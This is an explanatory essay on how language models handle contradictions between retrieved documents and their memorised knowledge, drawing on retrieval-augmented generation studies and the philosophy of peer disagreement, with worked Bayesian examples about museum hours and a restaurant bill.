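# How language models settle conflicts between sources in their context

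## What a model can do when its sources disagree

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can use two stores of information to answer a question. Its *context* is the text that arrives with the question, such as retrieved documents, tool output and earlier messages. Its *parametric memory* is what it learned in training and can state without any document (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). The model has to reply even when one store contains contradictions or the two contradict each other.

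Much of the contradictory text comes from search. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and places them in the context before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they joined a model of about 400 million parameters to an index of 21 million short Wikipedia passages. Part of the appeal was that an engineer could swap in a newer index when facts changed, without retraining the model.

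Even edited collections contain contradictions. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia, used a model to help search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions, and checked the hits by hand. They confirmed contradictions for 23 of the facts, or 3.3%, which is a lower bound because the search can miss some. Conflicts are more common on the open web. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) took questions that earlier annotators had labelled unambiguous and collected up to ten Google results for each. The results gave more than one answer to about a quarter of the questions. For example, they dated the release of Kendrick Lamar's first album to June 2003, July 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

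Conflicting information can also enter the context in other ways. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) deals with tools whose output contradicts what the model memorised. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) whose saved notes contradict their files of written procedures. Other models also write some of the text. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared 322 pairs of answers about baby care and pregnancy, each consisting of Google's AI-written summary and the web page extract on the same results page. The two gave mismatched numbers in 18.7% of pairs and opposite answers in 1.8%. Users also mistype and misremember, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, explicitly accounts for this.

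A *knowledge conflict* is any contradiction of this sort, and Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sorted them into three types that most later work has adopted:

- Context-memory conflict: the context contradicts parametric memory. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the case of a document that names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024, as head of Amazon Web Services, while the model's memory still has Andy Jassy.
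- Inter-context conflict: parts of the context contradict each other, as the Kendrick Lamar results do.
- Intra-memory conflict: parametric memory is itself inconsistent, so that two phrasings of one question get different answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counted only two notable earlier studies of it.

The types mix in practice. A model that reads two clashing pages has often memorised an answer of its own as well.

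### The museum on Thursday

Suppose that on a Thursday, someone asks a model what time a museum closes today. Three of the four search results list 5 pm, and the fourth lists 8 pm for Thursdays.

*Pooling* combines the sources' answers, or their probabilities, using an average or another fixed rule. The average of the four times is 5:45, but no page supports that time and nothing happens then. Averaging works well when several people have measured the same quantity, such as the length of a room, with scattered errors, because the errors partly cancel. It works badly when the sources describe different things.

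Pooling probabilities looks different, and Lewis and colleagues built it into their system. In the simpler of their two versions the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

To score an answer, the system multiplies the weight that the search component gives each passage by the probability that a generator would give that answer after reading only that passage, then adds the products. If four pages have equal weight, and three clearly say 5 pm while one clearly says 8 pm, 5 pm gets 0.75 and 8 pm gets 0.25, so the system answers 5 pm. A system that pastes all the pages into one prompt has no such formula, and any combining happens inside the network.

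*Deference to popularity* means siding with the claim that is repeated most or comes from the best-known source. If popularity is measured by counting pages, the answer is 5. This is a decent rule when the sources worked independently and each is right more often than not, or when a source is well known because it is accurate. People also use it. When the annotators hired by Liu and colleagues had to choose between conflicting answers, their most common reason was that the most pages supported the answer, ahead of the source's trustworthiness and their own common sense.

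The third strategy is to look for a *moderator*, a feature of the situation that changes the size or direction of an effect. The term comes from statistics, where moderators can explain why trials of one treatment disagree. Here the closing time depends on the day of the week, and today is Thursday, so the answer is 8 pm. All four pages are right, so the disagreement is an *apparent conflict*, which disappears once the conditions for each claim are stated. If the fourth page had given 8 pm for every day, the conflict would be *substantive*, and someone would have to weigh the evidence on each side.

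Apparent conflicts are common enough to make the search worthwhile. Liu and Roth describe questions whose answer depends on the place (which vaccine "our government" authorised first), the date, or which person the asker means (George Washington the president or George Washington the jazz trombonist). In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), annotators flagged the results of 297 out of 458 search queries as conflicting. They attributed only 5 of those conflicts to misinformation, so most called for something other than spotting a false page. The researchers curated the queries, so the overall rate of conflict may be different in ordinary searches.

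A model looking for a moderator, a condition that would explain why two sources disagree, can settle on a false one. Any two pages differ in dozens of ways, and some difference will always line up with the disagreement. For example, the idea that the page listing 8 pm gives summer hours is a guess unless a page mentions summer hours or other evidence supports it.

### Other replies, and when they make sense

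A model may follow the first document or the last. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles lean toward whichever article came first. Favoring the first document is defensible when a search engine has put the most relevant page on top. The last item deserves preference when the user has just corrected an earlier message. If the order is arbitrary, the model has no good reason to favor either position.

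A model can reasonably rely on its parametric memory when the fact is stable and the document is doubtful, such as a web page that lists London as the capital of Poland. Relying on memory makes little sense for facts like opening hours, which change after training ends.

*Hedging* is listing the competing claims without saying which is better supported, as in "some sources give 5 pm and others 8 pm". This may be the best reply on a matter of opinion or when the evidence is evenly balanced. In the museum example, it leaves the visitor to work out which time applies. *Who's Who* (2024) recommends that models tell users about a conflict instead of silently choosing, but a model can do that and still answer the question, by saying that the time is 8 pm tonight because it is Thursday and 5 pm on the days the other pages cover. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence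 Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a grading rule that fails a reply if it blends conflicting sources into one unqualified conclusion and passes it if it mentions the conflict, even with incomplete attribution. A reply that only hedges would pass, so a pass is not evidence that the model noticed the Thursday hours.

Declining to answer is right when a mistake would be serious and nothing in the context gives a reason to prefer one claim, as when two sources give different doses for the same drug. But declining whenever sources conflict would withhold answers the model could have worked out. *ReCon* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains a model to abstain whenever the retrieved passages contain conflicting candidate answers. Such a model would decline to answer the museum question. When the missing information is a fact about the user, such as the day of their visit, the model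 can instead ask or state its assumption, as OpenAI prescribes for requests whose intent is unclear.

Some systems therefore try to identify the kind of conflict before choosing a reply. The prompts in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) contain yes-or-no questions about whether all the answers in the search results could be correct at once, whether the topic is contentious, whether the answer changed over time, and whether some results are false. *ConflictRAG* (2026) assigns a response to each type of conflict. It uses the latest source when the documents come from different periods, presents every view with attribution when they express opinions, and otherwise scores the documents on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. *ConflictRAG* acknowledges that the consistency score may favour an incorrect majority. The museum question would be a good test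 of such a scheme, because a system that classifies it as a factual contradiction would have to weigh three pages that agree against one that disagrees.

### Credence, log-odds and Bayes' rule

A web page's claim about closing times is *testimony*: a claim offered on someone's word, whose weight depends on the reliability of the person or body making it. Probability gives a way to do the weighing. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a credence of 0.8 means odds of 4. Bayes' rule tells how a new report should change the odds:

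$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds. Taking the logarithm turns the multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence add up.

If the fourth page in the museum example didn't include the word "Thursday", the pages would flatly contradict each other. If 5 pm and 8 pm are the only possibilities, equally likely at the start, and each page is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, then each page has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The three pages that say 5 pm each multiply the odds of 5 pm by 4, and the page that says 8 pm divides them by 4. The final odds are 16 to 1, which is a credence of 16/17, or about 0.94. In natural logarithms, each page adds or subtracts 1.39, so the total is 3 × 1.39 −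 1.39, or about 2.77.

That result depends heavily on the three pages being independent. If they had all copied one listing, together they would contribute only a single factor of 4, the fourth page would cancel it, and the credence would return to 0.5.

Bayes' rule also differs from averaging. If two independent pages would each justify a credence of 0.8 on their own, together they justify 0.94, whereas averaging gives 0.8. The difference matters for conciliationism, the philosophical view that people should move their credence toward that of a peer who disagrees with them, because averaging is the most obvious way to do that.

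Putting "Thursday" back changes the likelihood ratios. A page of general opening hours would look much the same whether or not the museum stays open late one evening a week, so its ratio is close to 1, say 1.25. A page that gives 8 pm for Thursdays is far more likely to exist if the museum does close at 8 on Thursdays, so its ratio is higher, say 20. The odds of 5 pm become 1.25³/20, about 0.1, and the credence in 5 pm falls to 0.09. The numbers are invented, but they show that the moderator enters the calculation by changing how much each page bears on tonight's closing time. The three-to-one majority then counts for little.

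### Why the answer does not reveal the strategy

A model could reply 8 pm for several reasons. It may have connected the fourth page with the day, but it may also have followed the last document, favoured the museum's own website (if the fourth page came from there), or memorised 8 pm in training. Pooling could also produce this reply. If the search component gave the Thursday page a weight of 0.55 because the query contained the word "Thursday", 8 pm would get a probability of 0.55 under the formula of Lewis and colleagues. A reply of 5 pm is also ambiguous, since a model could reach it by counting the majority, following the first document or pooling probabilities.

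Experimenters get around this by changing one feature of the prompt and keeping the rest fixed. If they move the Thursday page from last place to first, a model that follows the last document switches to 5. If they ask about Tuesday instead, a model that uses the day changes its answer, while the others don't. If they remove all the pages, the model gives its memorised answer.

Experiments on document order show why a document's position needs to be separated from its relevance. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), models seemed to rely most on the first documents when these were in the search engine's order. When the documents were shuffled, the models relied about equally on all positions. They had been favoring relevant documents rather than early ones, at least in those fairly short prompts. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that read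 images as well as text, moving only the passage with the answer and keeping the other passages in the same order. These models did better when that passage came early, and performance recovered somewhat at late positions in only one of six pairings of model and dataset.

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) varied the balance of arguments given to nine models from 2024 and 2025. They asked neutral questions on matters of opinion and supplied no arguments, arguments for one side, an even split, or a three-to-one split, always in random order. When given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed it every time. Including one favourable argument among the hostile ones cut that to 6.7%. A model that sided with the majority of arguments would still have opposed the law. Llama may have already favoured the law from its training,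 which the condition with no arguments is meant to check.

The effect of repetition is just as easy to isolate. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. The 2.8-billion-parameter model in the Pythia family of research models followed the false statement in about 29% of prompts. When the statement appeared twice in a row, every Pythia model followed it in 85 to 97% of prompts. A verbatim copy is about equally likely to appear whether the statement is true or false (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so it should not change a model's answer.

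The same experiments give two reasons for caution when inferring a model's strategy. Some of the smaller models could not name a single book's author even without a conflict, so they were not overriding a memory when they repeated a false author from the context. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when asked a plain question, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, for the model to complete.

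## The restaurant bill: whether to move toward a peer who disagrees

The museum visitor had no opinion about the closing time before reading the pages. Philosophers have mostly studied a harder situation, in which someone has already worked out an answer and then finds that an equally good judge has worked out a different one. The standard case comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007).

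Five people finish dinner. They can all see the total, and they agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. A man and his friend each work out the shares in their heads. He becomes highly confident that each share is $43, while she becomes highly confident that it is $45. They have done this at many dinners and usually agree, and when they don't, she is right as often as he is. Tonight neither is unusually tired or has had more wine than the other, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks the man should now give the two amounts roughly equal credence.

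Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose that 21 amounts are initially equally plausible, and that each friend finds the right one 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 20 wrong ones at random. If they answer $43 and $45, each of those amounts has a probability of about 0.49, and the probability that both friends are wrong is about 0.02. The average, $44, has a probability of about 0.001. So "splitting the difference" in this debate means dividing one's confidence between the two answers, and nobody recommends paying $44. If both friends had said $43, its probability would have been above 0.999.

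Two people are *epistemic peers* about a claim if they have equally good evidence and are equally able to judge it. They are therefore equally likely to be right about the claim, as Matheson notes in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*. Conciliationists think that peers who disagree should move toward each other's credences. On the *steadfast view*, they may keep their own credences despite the disagreement.

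### Judging the dispute without the disputed sum

According to Christensen, the diner would have said before the bill came that if he and his friend disagreed, either was equally likely to have made a mistake. Finding his own calculation convincing now is no reason to change that estimate, because he already knew that he would. Christensen compares the friends to two equally good watches that show 4:10 and 4:20, since wearing one of them doesn't make it more accurate.

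Under the independence requirement, the diner must set aside his reasoning about the disputed matter when deciding who probably made the mistake. Otherwise he could argue that the share is $43 and she said $45, so she must have made the mistake, and she could argue the same way against him. He may still discount her opinion for reasons independent of the dispute. For example, if she insists that her child is the best violinist in the school, he can discount her opinion because he knew before hearing the child play that parents tend to overrate their children.

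Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turned this idea into a rule, the *equal weight view*:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{I am right})=P_{\text{prior}}(\text{I would be right}\mid\text{circumstances of the disagreement})$$

The prior here is a person's estimate of how likely they are to be right in a disagreement, setting aside their own reasoning about the question and whatever they know of the other person's. It need not be a belief they held earlier. With a peer, the estimate is 50%. If the diner knows that his friend can't think straight in hot weather, and would expect to be right in 80% of their hot-weather disputes, then on a hot evening he may be 80% confident that he is right.

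Elga's main argument is that any other policy lets people conclude without good evidence that they are better judges than their peers. Imagine two equally good judges who disagree about the winners of 100 close horse races and never learn the official results. If one of them may be 70% confident in her own call each time, she should expect to have been right in about 70 of the disputes, and so to be the better judge, even though she has learned only that they disagree. Elga calls favoring one's own judgment this way the *extra weight view*. Language models, too, have to give their own answers some weight against other people's.

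Absurd answers are a problem for the equal weight view. In Christensen's variant, the friend announces that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Her track record is as good as before, yet the diner can surely dismiss this answer. Christensen's explanation is that the diner has checked that a share can't exceed the total. This check is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and he has no reason to think that she has done it. Elga's explanation is that, before the meal, the diner would have expected to be right in most disputes where her answer struck him as insane. If she found his answer just as insane, and each had been right in half of the past disputes of that kind, the odds would be even again. Bogardus (2009) finds both explanations inadequate and appeals instead to a difference between knowing something from reports and being directly acquainted with it.

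Equal weight also seems to demand too much doubt. Capable people disagree about nearly every interesting question in politics and philosophy, so anyone who accepts the view might have to give up nearly every conviction. Elga replies that such people are often not peers in the relevant sense. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and they have also disagreed about souls, rights and withholding treatment from terminally ill infants. Even after Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth has been wrong on most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right on this one.

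That reply is a little too convenient, because Beth can deny that Ann is her peer in the same way. If both had to set aside all the disputed questions, they might be peers again. Christensen instead mostly accepts the consequence that philosophers, at least, should hold many of their controversial positions less confidently than they do.

Experts do not always respond to disagreement as he thinks they should. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, 2018) surveyed climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists, students and alumni. Only the astrophysicists were inclined to move toward peers who disagreed with them. Climate scientists were also more willing than astrophysicists to doubt that a dissenter from the dominant theories was well informed, which is roughly Ann's attitude to Beth.

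### Can the same evidence support two answers?

Richard Feldman's *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* starts from a class in which atheists and theists agreed that "reasonable people can disagree". Feldman asks whether that can be true of peers who have fully discussed a topic and withheld nothing. People with different evidence can reasonably disagree. For example, one person might hear the six o'clock forecast of rain and go to bed, while another stays up and hears the forecast change. Once they tell each other in the morning what they heard, continuing to disagree is much harder to defend.

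Feldman's answer depends on the *uniqueness thesis*, which he explained in an interview with the University of Rochester. It holds that a body of evidence justifies exactly one attitude toward a claim: believing it, disbelieving it or suspending judgment. If so, the atheist and the theist can't both be responding reasonably to the evidence they share. If neither has an independent sign of who has misread it, neither can tell whether their own belief is the reasonable one. Feldman concludes that in this case both should therefore suspend judgment about whether God exists.

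Kelly (2010) points out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that three attitudes (belief, disbelief and suspended judgment) are too few to describe every compromise between peers. An atheist and an agnostic can't compromise by suspending judgment, since the agnostic already has. They can compromise if their views are expressed as credences. If the agnostic's credence that God exists is 0.5 and the atheist's is 0.1, giving the two views equal weight would bring both to 0.3.

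The uniqueness thesis is harder to defend. When a jury splits, it seems harsh to conclude that some jurors must be unreasonable. The thesis looks even more demanding when stated in credences, because for a Bayesian it means that there is a single correct set of starting probabilities and that even the slightest departure from it is irrational. Kelly imagines two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other with a slightly lower one, who have both recognised all along that either credence would be reasonable. He sees no reason for them to change their credences when they meet. Holley (2013) objects in *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* that Feldman treats a clash of basic starting points as if it were an ordinary dispute over evidence, where people agree on the background.

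Christensen finds uniqueness attractive and illustrates its appeal with two doctors who have studied the same patient and the same literature. One puts 65% on the simpler diagnosis, and the other puts 65% on a diagnosis that fits the data a little better. The treatment for the simpler diagnosis is excruciating. It would be strange for the first doctor to order it while admitting that her colleague's opposite probabilities were just as well supported. But Christensen also argues that conciliationism can survive without uniqueness. Even if several ways of weighing simplicity against fit are rational, not every way is, so a large gap between two opinions is some evidence that at least one of them is outside the rational range. That seems right, and it makes small disagreements much less worrying than large ones.

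### Kelly's case for the original evidence

Thomas Kelly (2006) at first defended a strongly steadfast view. Suppose one of two peers has read the evidence correctly and the other hasn't. Conciliationists treat the two as symmetrical, but Kelly asked why reading the evidence correctly shouldn't count as a relevant difference. He also compared two imaginary worlds with identical arguments about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two. Opinion is split in one world, while everybody in the other happens to favor one box. He thought a student who has studied all the arguments should be equally confident in both worlds, because the number of people who hold a view adds nothing to the arguments for it.

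In Christensen's counterexample, the restaurant table includes 17 expert calculators who all get $45. The diner would be irrational to stay fully confident in $43 on the grounds that he may have added correctly, even if he did. Likewise, a doctor who learns that she has taken a drug that causes 99% of people to get dosages wrong should have her prescription checked, even if she is in the unaffected 1%. Actual disagreement matters more than possible disagreement because it is evidence that a mistake has occurred.

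Kelly came to accept much of this. His later paper describes a mathematician who proves a conjecture and correctly recognises that her proof is sound, but her colleagues, each checking the proof independently, all say it is unsound. She should become less confident, starting with the first colleague's verdict. But she still has the proof, and Kelly thinks it should continue to count.

On Kelly's *total evidence view*, what someone should believe depends on both the first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question, and the higher-order evidence, which bears on whether anyone has judged the first-order evidence well. Suppose the shared evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis, and one peer arrives at 0.2 while the other misreads the evidence and arrives at 0.8. Equal weight would move both to 0.5. Kelly thinks both should end up between 0.2 and 0.5, because the two opinions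 pull them toward the middle while the evidence still points against the hypothesis. He gives no formula for where. As more peers judge the evidence independently, their opinions count for more and the original evidence for less, although peers who share a source or a teacher add less than the same number of independent peers would. The $450 answer is a simple case on this view because what the diner knows about the total overwhelms his friend's opinion.

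In Kelly's best argument against equal weight, two people overestimate a probability. Their evidence supports 0.3, but one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They split the difference and settle on 0.8. If rationality requires only that they split the difference, two unreasonable opinions have produced a reasonable one. A conciliationist can answer that the pair handled the disagreement properly but are still at fault for misreading the evidence. Christensen says something similar about a forecaster who misreads the weather data and then ignores a colleague who disagrees. She has made two mistakes, while the colleague, who read the data correctly but ignored her, has made one.

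Kelly had considered an answer of this kind. If the peers at 0.2 and 0.8 both move to 0.5, they then have the same evidence and the same credence, yet only the one who started at 0.2 would count as reasonable. Kelly finds this unacceptable. His point is a good one about whether the resulting belief is well founded, but it is less helpful as advice, because neither peer knows which of them misread the evidence.

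The main difficulty for the total evidence view is that the person who has judged correctly and the person who has judged wrongly may feel equally sure. Kelly replies that they are not equally justified. Someone who recognises that the evidence supports a conclusion has a reason to believe it that the other person lacks, even if the two states feel the same. He therefore thinks that Elga's horse-race argument does not apply to his view. He does not recommend being 70% confident in one's own answer in every dispute, since one's own reading will sometimes be the worse one. This answers the charge of automatic self-promotion, but it gives the diner no way to find out whether he should hold firm tonight. The independence requirement is easier to follow for someone who needs a policy.

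### Confidence and what one knows about oneself

Jennifer Lackey (2010) argues in *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance* that how far someone should move depends on how confident they were and how well justified that confidence was, so no single rule covers every case. Someone with well-justified high confidence may stand firm if they also have *personal information*, which is knowledge about their own state of mind that they lack about the other person's. The diner knows that he isn't joking or daydreaming, but he can't be equally sure about his friend. If she says $450, a joke or a lapse on her side is therefore the better explanation. But an ordinary arithmetic error by either of them is enough to explain an answer of $45, so in that case he should move.

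Lackey argues in *What should we do when we disagree?* (2010) that both older camps have trouble accounting for how many people are on each side. She says steadfast philosophers can't explain why a crowd of independent dissenters should eventually change someone's mind, and conciliationists give a single dissenter too much influence over someone whom many other peers support. Personal information helps explain why the crowd matters, since one friend may be joking but seventeen probably aren't. Elga would reject the second complaint because he counts every peer. If 99 people get one answer to a sum and one person gets another, he thinks the one should give way. Worsnip's *What Disagreement about Disagreement?* (2014) defends another moderate position, on which the resilience of a belief determines how much its holder should concede.

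Lackey's view may let confident people ignore their critics. Besong argues that it gives the wrong verdict in a variation on the case of Tom Grabit, a stock example about an eyewitness to a library theft. Christensen's lottery case supports the same objection. A million-ticket lottery prints three six-digit numbers on each ticket, and their sum is the ticket's entry. The diner adds up his friend's numbers, finds no match and is almost certain that she has lost. Then she adds them and announces that she has won. His confidence that she had lost was extremely high and well justified, but it should now fall a long way.

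Lackey's best defense is that she never meant justified confidence to be enough without personal information. If he can see that the friend is sober, attentive and serious, he loses his advantage and has to treat the friend's sum like his own. The defense works for the lottery ticket, but it also brings Lackey much closer to Christensen, who agrees that people often know more about their own alertness than about anyone else's, and that they may use this knowledge because it doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning.

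### Whether conciliationism defeats itself

Able philosophers reject conciliationism, and Weatherson uses this against the equal weight view. A defender of that view who treats those critics as peers should, by its own rule, lose much of their confidence in it. At some point they would no longer believe it firmly enough to apply it to restaurant bills.

One response is to exempt conciliationism from its own demands, but an exemption needs a reason other than convenience. Bogardus offers one, using the distinction he applies to absurd answers. He argues that someone who is directly acquainted with the truth of a claim need not treat it like a claim known from reports. Critics of conciliationism can reply that they are directly acquainted with its falsity.

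Christensen admitted in an interview with the philosophy site 3:16 AM that disagreement about conciliationism had made him significantly less confident in it, though he suspected that he was "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be". He also mentioned a hypothetical drug that makes people wrong about everything, including how to correct for the drug, and said he didn't know the rational response to taking it. The objection shows that a conciliationist can't be fully confident in the view, but not that the view is false, since a claim can be true even if nobody is currently in a position to believe it firmly.

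### Three ways to combine two credences

Taking a peer seriously need not mean averaging, and Elga says explicitly that his view does not in general call for it. Suppose that two peers give the same claim credences of 0.8 and 0.7. The linear average is

$$p=\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}=0.75$$

Geometric pooling multiplies the credences, takes the square root, does the same for the negation, and rescales so that the two results add up to 1:

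$$p=\frac{\sqrt{p_1p_2}}{\sqrt{p_1p_2}+\sqrt{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}}\approx 0.753$$

Easwaran and colleagues, in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), propose a multiplicative rule, which leaves out the square roots:

$$p=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}=\frac{0.56}{0.62}\approx 0.90$$

The linear average is appropriate when one of the two people has the right credence and each is equally likely to be that person. Half of 0.8 plus half of 0.7 then gives 0.75. Averaging is also easy to repeat across a group. In the DeGroot model, which Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) describe in *Change My View?* as strongly conciliationist, each person repeatedly replaces their credence with a weighted average of their neighbors' credences.

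One problem with linear averaging is that its result can depend on whether peers average before or after learning new evidence. Suppose two peers assign a claim probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and are about to learn something four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they average first, they both move to 0.5 and then to 0.8. If they learn the new fact first, they move to about 0.94 and 0.5, which average to 0.72. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, finds the same kind of failure in Elga's framework.

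Geometric pooling avoids this problem because it averages log-odds. A new fact that shifts both people's log-odds by the same amount also shifts the average by that amount, so the pair reach 0.8 whether they pool before or after learning the fact. It suits people who share their evidence, may each have misjudged its strength, and expect to keep learning together.

The multiplicative rule adds log-odds, as Bayes' rule did for the independent museum pages. It suits two people who started at 0.5 and then gathered separate evidence, such as polls of different voters. If they started from some other shared credence, the sum should include that starting point only once. A peer who remains at 0.5 has no effect under this rule, whereas averaging would pull someone at 0.8 down to 0.65. For two forecasters who have studied the same weather data, the rule's result of 0.90 would usually be too high,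 because it counts the data twice. Kelly's related complaint, in early steadfast work, is that someone who has already weighed the evidence behind a peer's opinion may be double-counting if they treat the opinion as further evidence.

Agreement can still raise confidence when people share the same evidence. The two diners read the same bill, but the bill determines the answer, and they can get it wrong only through separate arithmetic mistakes. Their agreement on $43 would therefore raise its probability from 0.95 to above 0.999. The forecasters' data, by contrast, leaves tomorrow's rain uncertain however carefully they read it.

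For credences of 0.8 and 0.2, all three formulas give 0.5, so no one can choose among them by considering only the evenly balanced disputes that make equal weight look obvious.

### When the friends are adding up different things

The debate usually assumes that the parties are judging the same proposition, that they share their evidence and that they know how reliable they both are. Christensen relaxes the last two assumptions but keeps the first. If a friend's poll has a slightly smaller sample, or if she is slightly worse at arithmetic, he thinks her opinion should still move him substantially, though less than a peer's would. If he knows little about her, her opinion should still count unless he has reason to think he is unusually well placed to judge.

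Feldman describes some disagreements as merely apparent. Two people may argue about whether John went to the bank when one means a financial institution and the other a riverside. More subtly, one person may be "against" pornography because it does social harm and another "for" it because it should be legal, even though they could agree on both points.

The two friends splitting the restaurant bill could also both be right. Suppose the group owes $10 for parking as well. The diner calculates each person's share of the meal as $43, while his friend adds $2 each for parking and gets $45. Christensen infers from the friends' reliability and shared evidence that at least one of them must have made a mistake, but that inference fails here. If each moves halfway toward the other, both become less confident in something true. The pooling formulas don't apply either, because they combine credences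 in a single claim and the friends are making two different claims.

The friends may not notice that they are working on different sums, because each hears only a different number. But the disagreement is a reason to suspect a misunderstanding. Using the earlier figures, two friends working on the same sum disagree a little under 10% of the time. If there was initially a 2% chance that they had different sums in mind, and different sums always give different answers, that chance rises to about 17% once they disagree. The diner should ask whether her figure includes the parking before he changes his mind about the meal. If it does, they can both be confident again. If it doesn't, $43 and $45 are still about equally likely, and they should check with a calculator.

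## A model's own answer against an outside answer

In the restaurant case, the diner had worked out his own figure before he heard his friend's. Similarly, a language model may have memorised an answer before it reads a document, a tool's output or a user's message that contradicts it. The first experiments on how models respond to such conflicts seemed to give opposite results.

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same type. Models often ignored the edited passage and gave the answer they had memorised. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the editing caused this. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA that also mentions the Washington Monument, the old answer is easy to recover. Given a sentence like this, ChatGPT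 answered Washington D.C.

Xie and colleagues therefore made better false evidence. They asked eight models questions without any documents and had each one write a passage supporting its answer. Then they chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage for it from scratch. In one of these passages, Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and has a royal palace and museums. To test only firm memories, the researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own passage. On the remaining questions, models that saw only the false passage usually adopted its answer. When they saw both passages, they tended to give the answer that matched their memory. *ConflictBank* (Su and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 533,000 claims with evidence, produced the same two results, according to Triedman and Shmatikov.

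### Why the early results disagreed

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites two early results: 47% of answers came from memory in Longpre and colleagues' study, and 96% came from the document in Xie and colleagues' study. The paper calls this a gap of 49 points, but it is subtracting a memory figure from a document figure. If the rest of the answers in the older Longpre study came from the document, the document figures are 53% and 96%, a gap of 43 points.

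Jeripity Venkata, like Xie and colleagues, explains it by the quality of the evidence, and adds that studies of knowledge conflict have mixed up three situations. In the first, the model only reads a document, and the document's coherence matters most. In the second, the model's own answer is also a factor, for example because the model has already given it, and how well the model has learned the fact matters most. In the third, the instructions determine which source the model should follow.

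To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions about facts, such as who directed a film, and paired each question with a one-sentence false claim. The table shows the percentage of replies that were correct without a document, then the percentage that followed the false claim in each situation. The last column is based on 100 of the questions.

| Model | Right with no document | Claim shown alone | Claim shown after the model has answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
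|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 99 | 85 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 98 | 84 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 98 | 96 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 85 | 73 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40 | 96 | 53 | 71 |

Most models were less likely to follow a false claim if they had already given their own answer, especially on famous subjects. Claude followed the false claim on 95% of obscure subjects and 72% of famous ones. GPT-5.5 became more resistant only when the earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation. When the user wrote "You said" and quoted the answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the false claim 98% of the time, compared with 70% for Llama and 80% for DeepSeek.

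Jeripity Venkata calls the instructions the most powerful variable in the study. That is true of four models but not of DeepSeek, which resisted more after committing to an answer than when told to use its own knowledge. The experiment also provides little evidence about coherence, since every claim was a single bare sentence. The best evidence on coherence is still the older comparison, in which Xie and colleagues tried both swapped names and freshly written passages on the same models. But the bare sentences do show that a document needn't be elaborate to override a model's own answer. It may be enough that nothing in the document points back to the old answer.

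Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied the third situation more closely in *Task Matters*. They asked each question in several phrasings to find each model's own answer, then presented the same conflict in different tasks. Suppose a model's own answer is that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A passage could contradict this plausibly, by attributing the grooves to the gravity of Mars, or implausibly, by attributing them to a dance party. The model might have to copy out the sentence with the answer, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, or report both views.

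Conflict hardly affected copying, but it lowered scores on all the other tasks, including those where the instructions named the source to use. On these, GPT-5.2 still drew on the source it should have ignored. When it had to answer from memory alone, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. When it had to answer from the passage alone, an implausible contradiction lowered its score by about 31 points.

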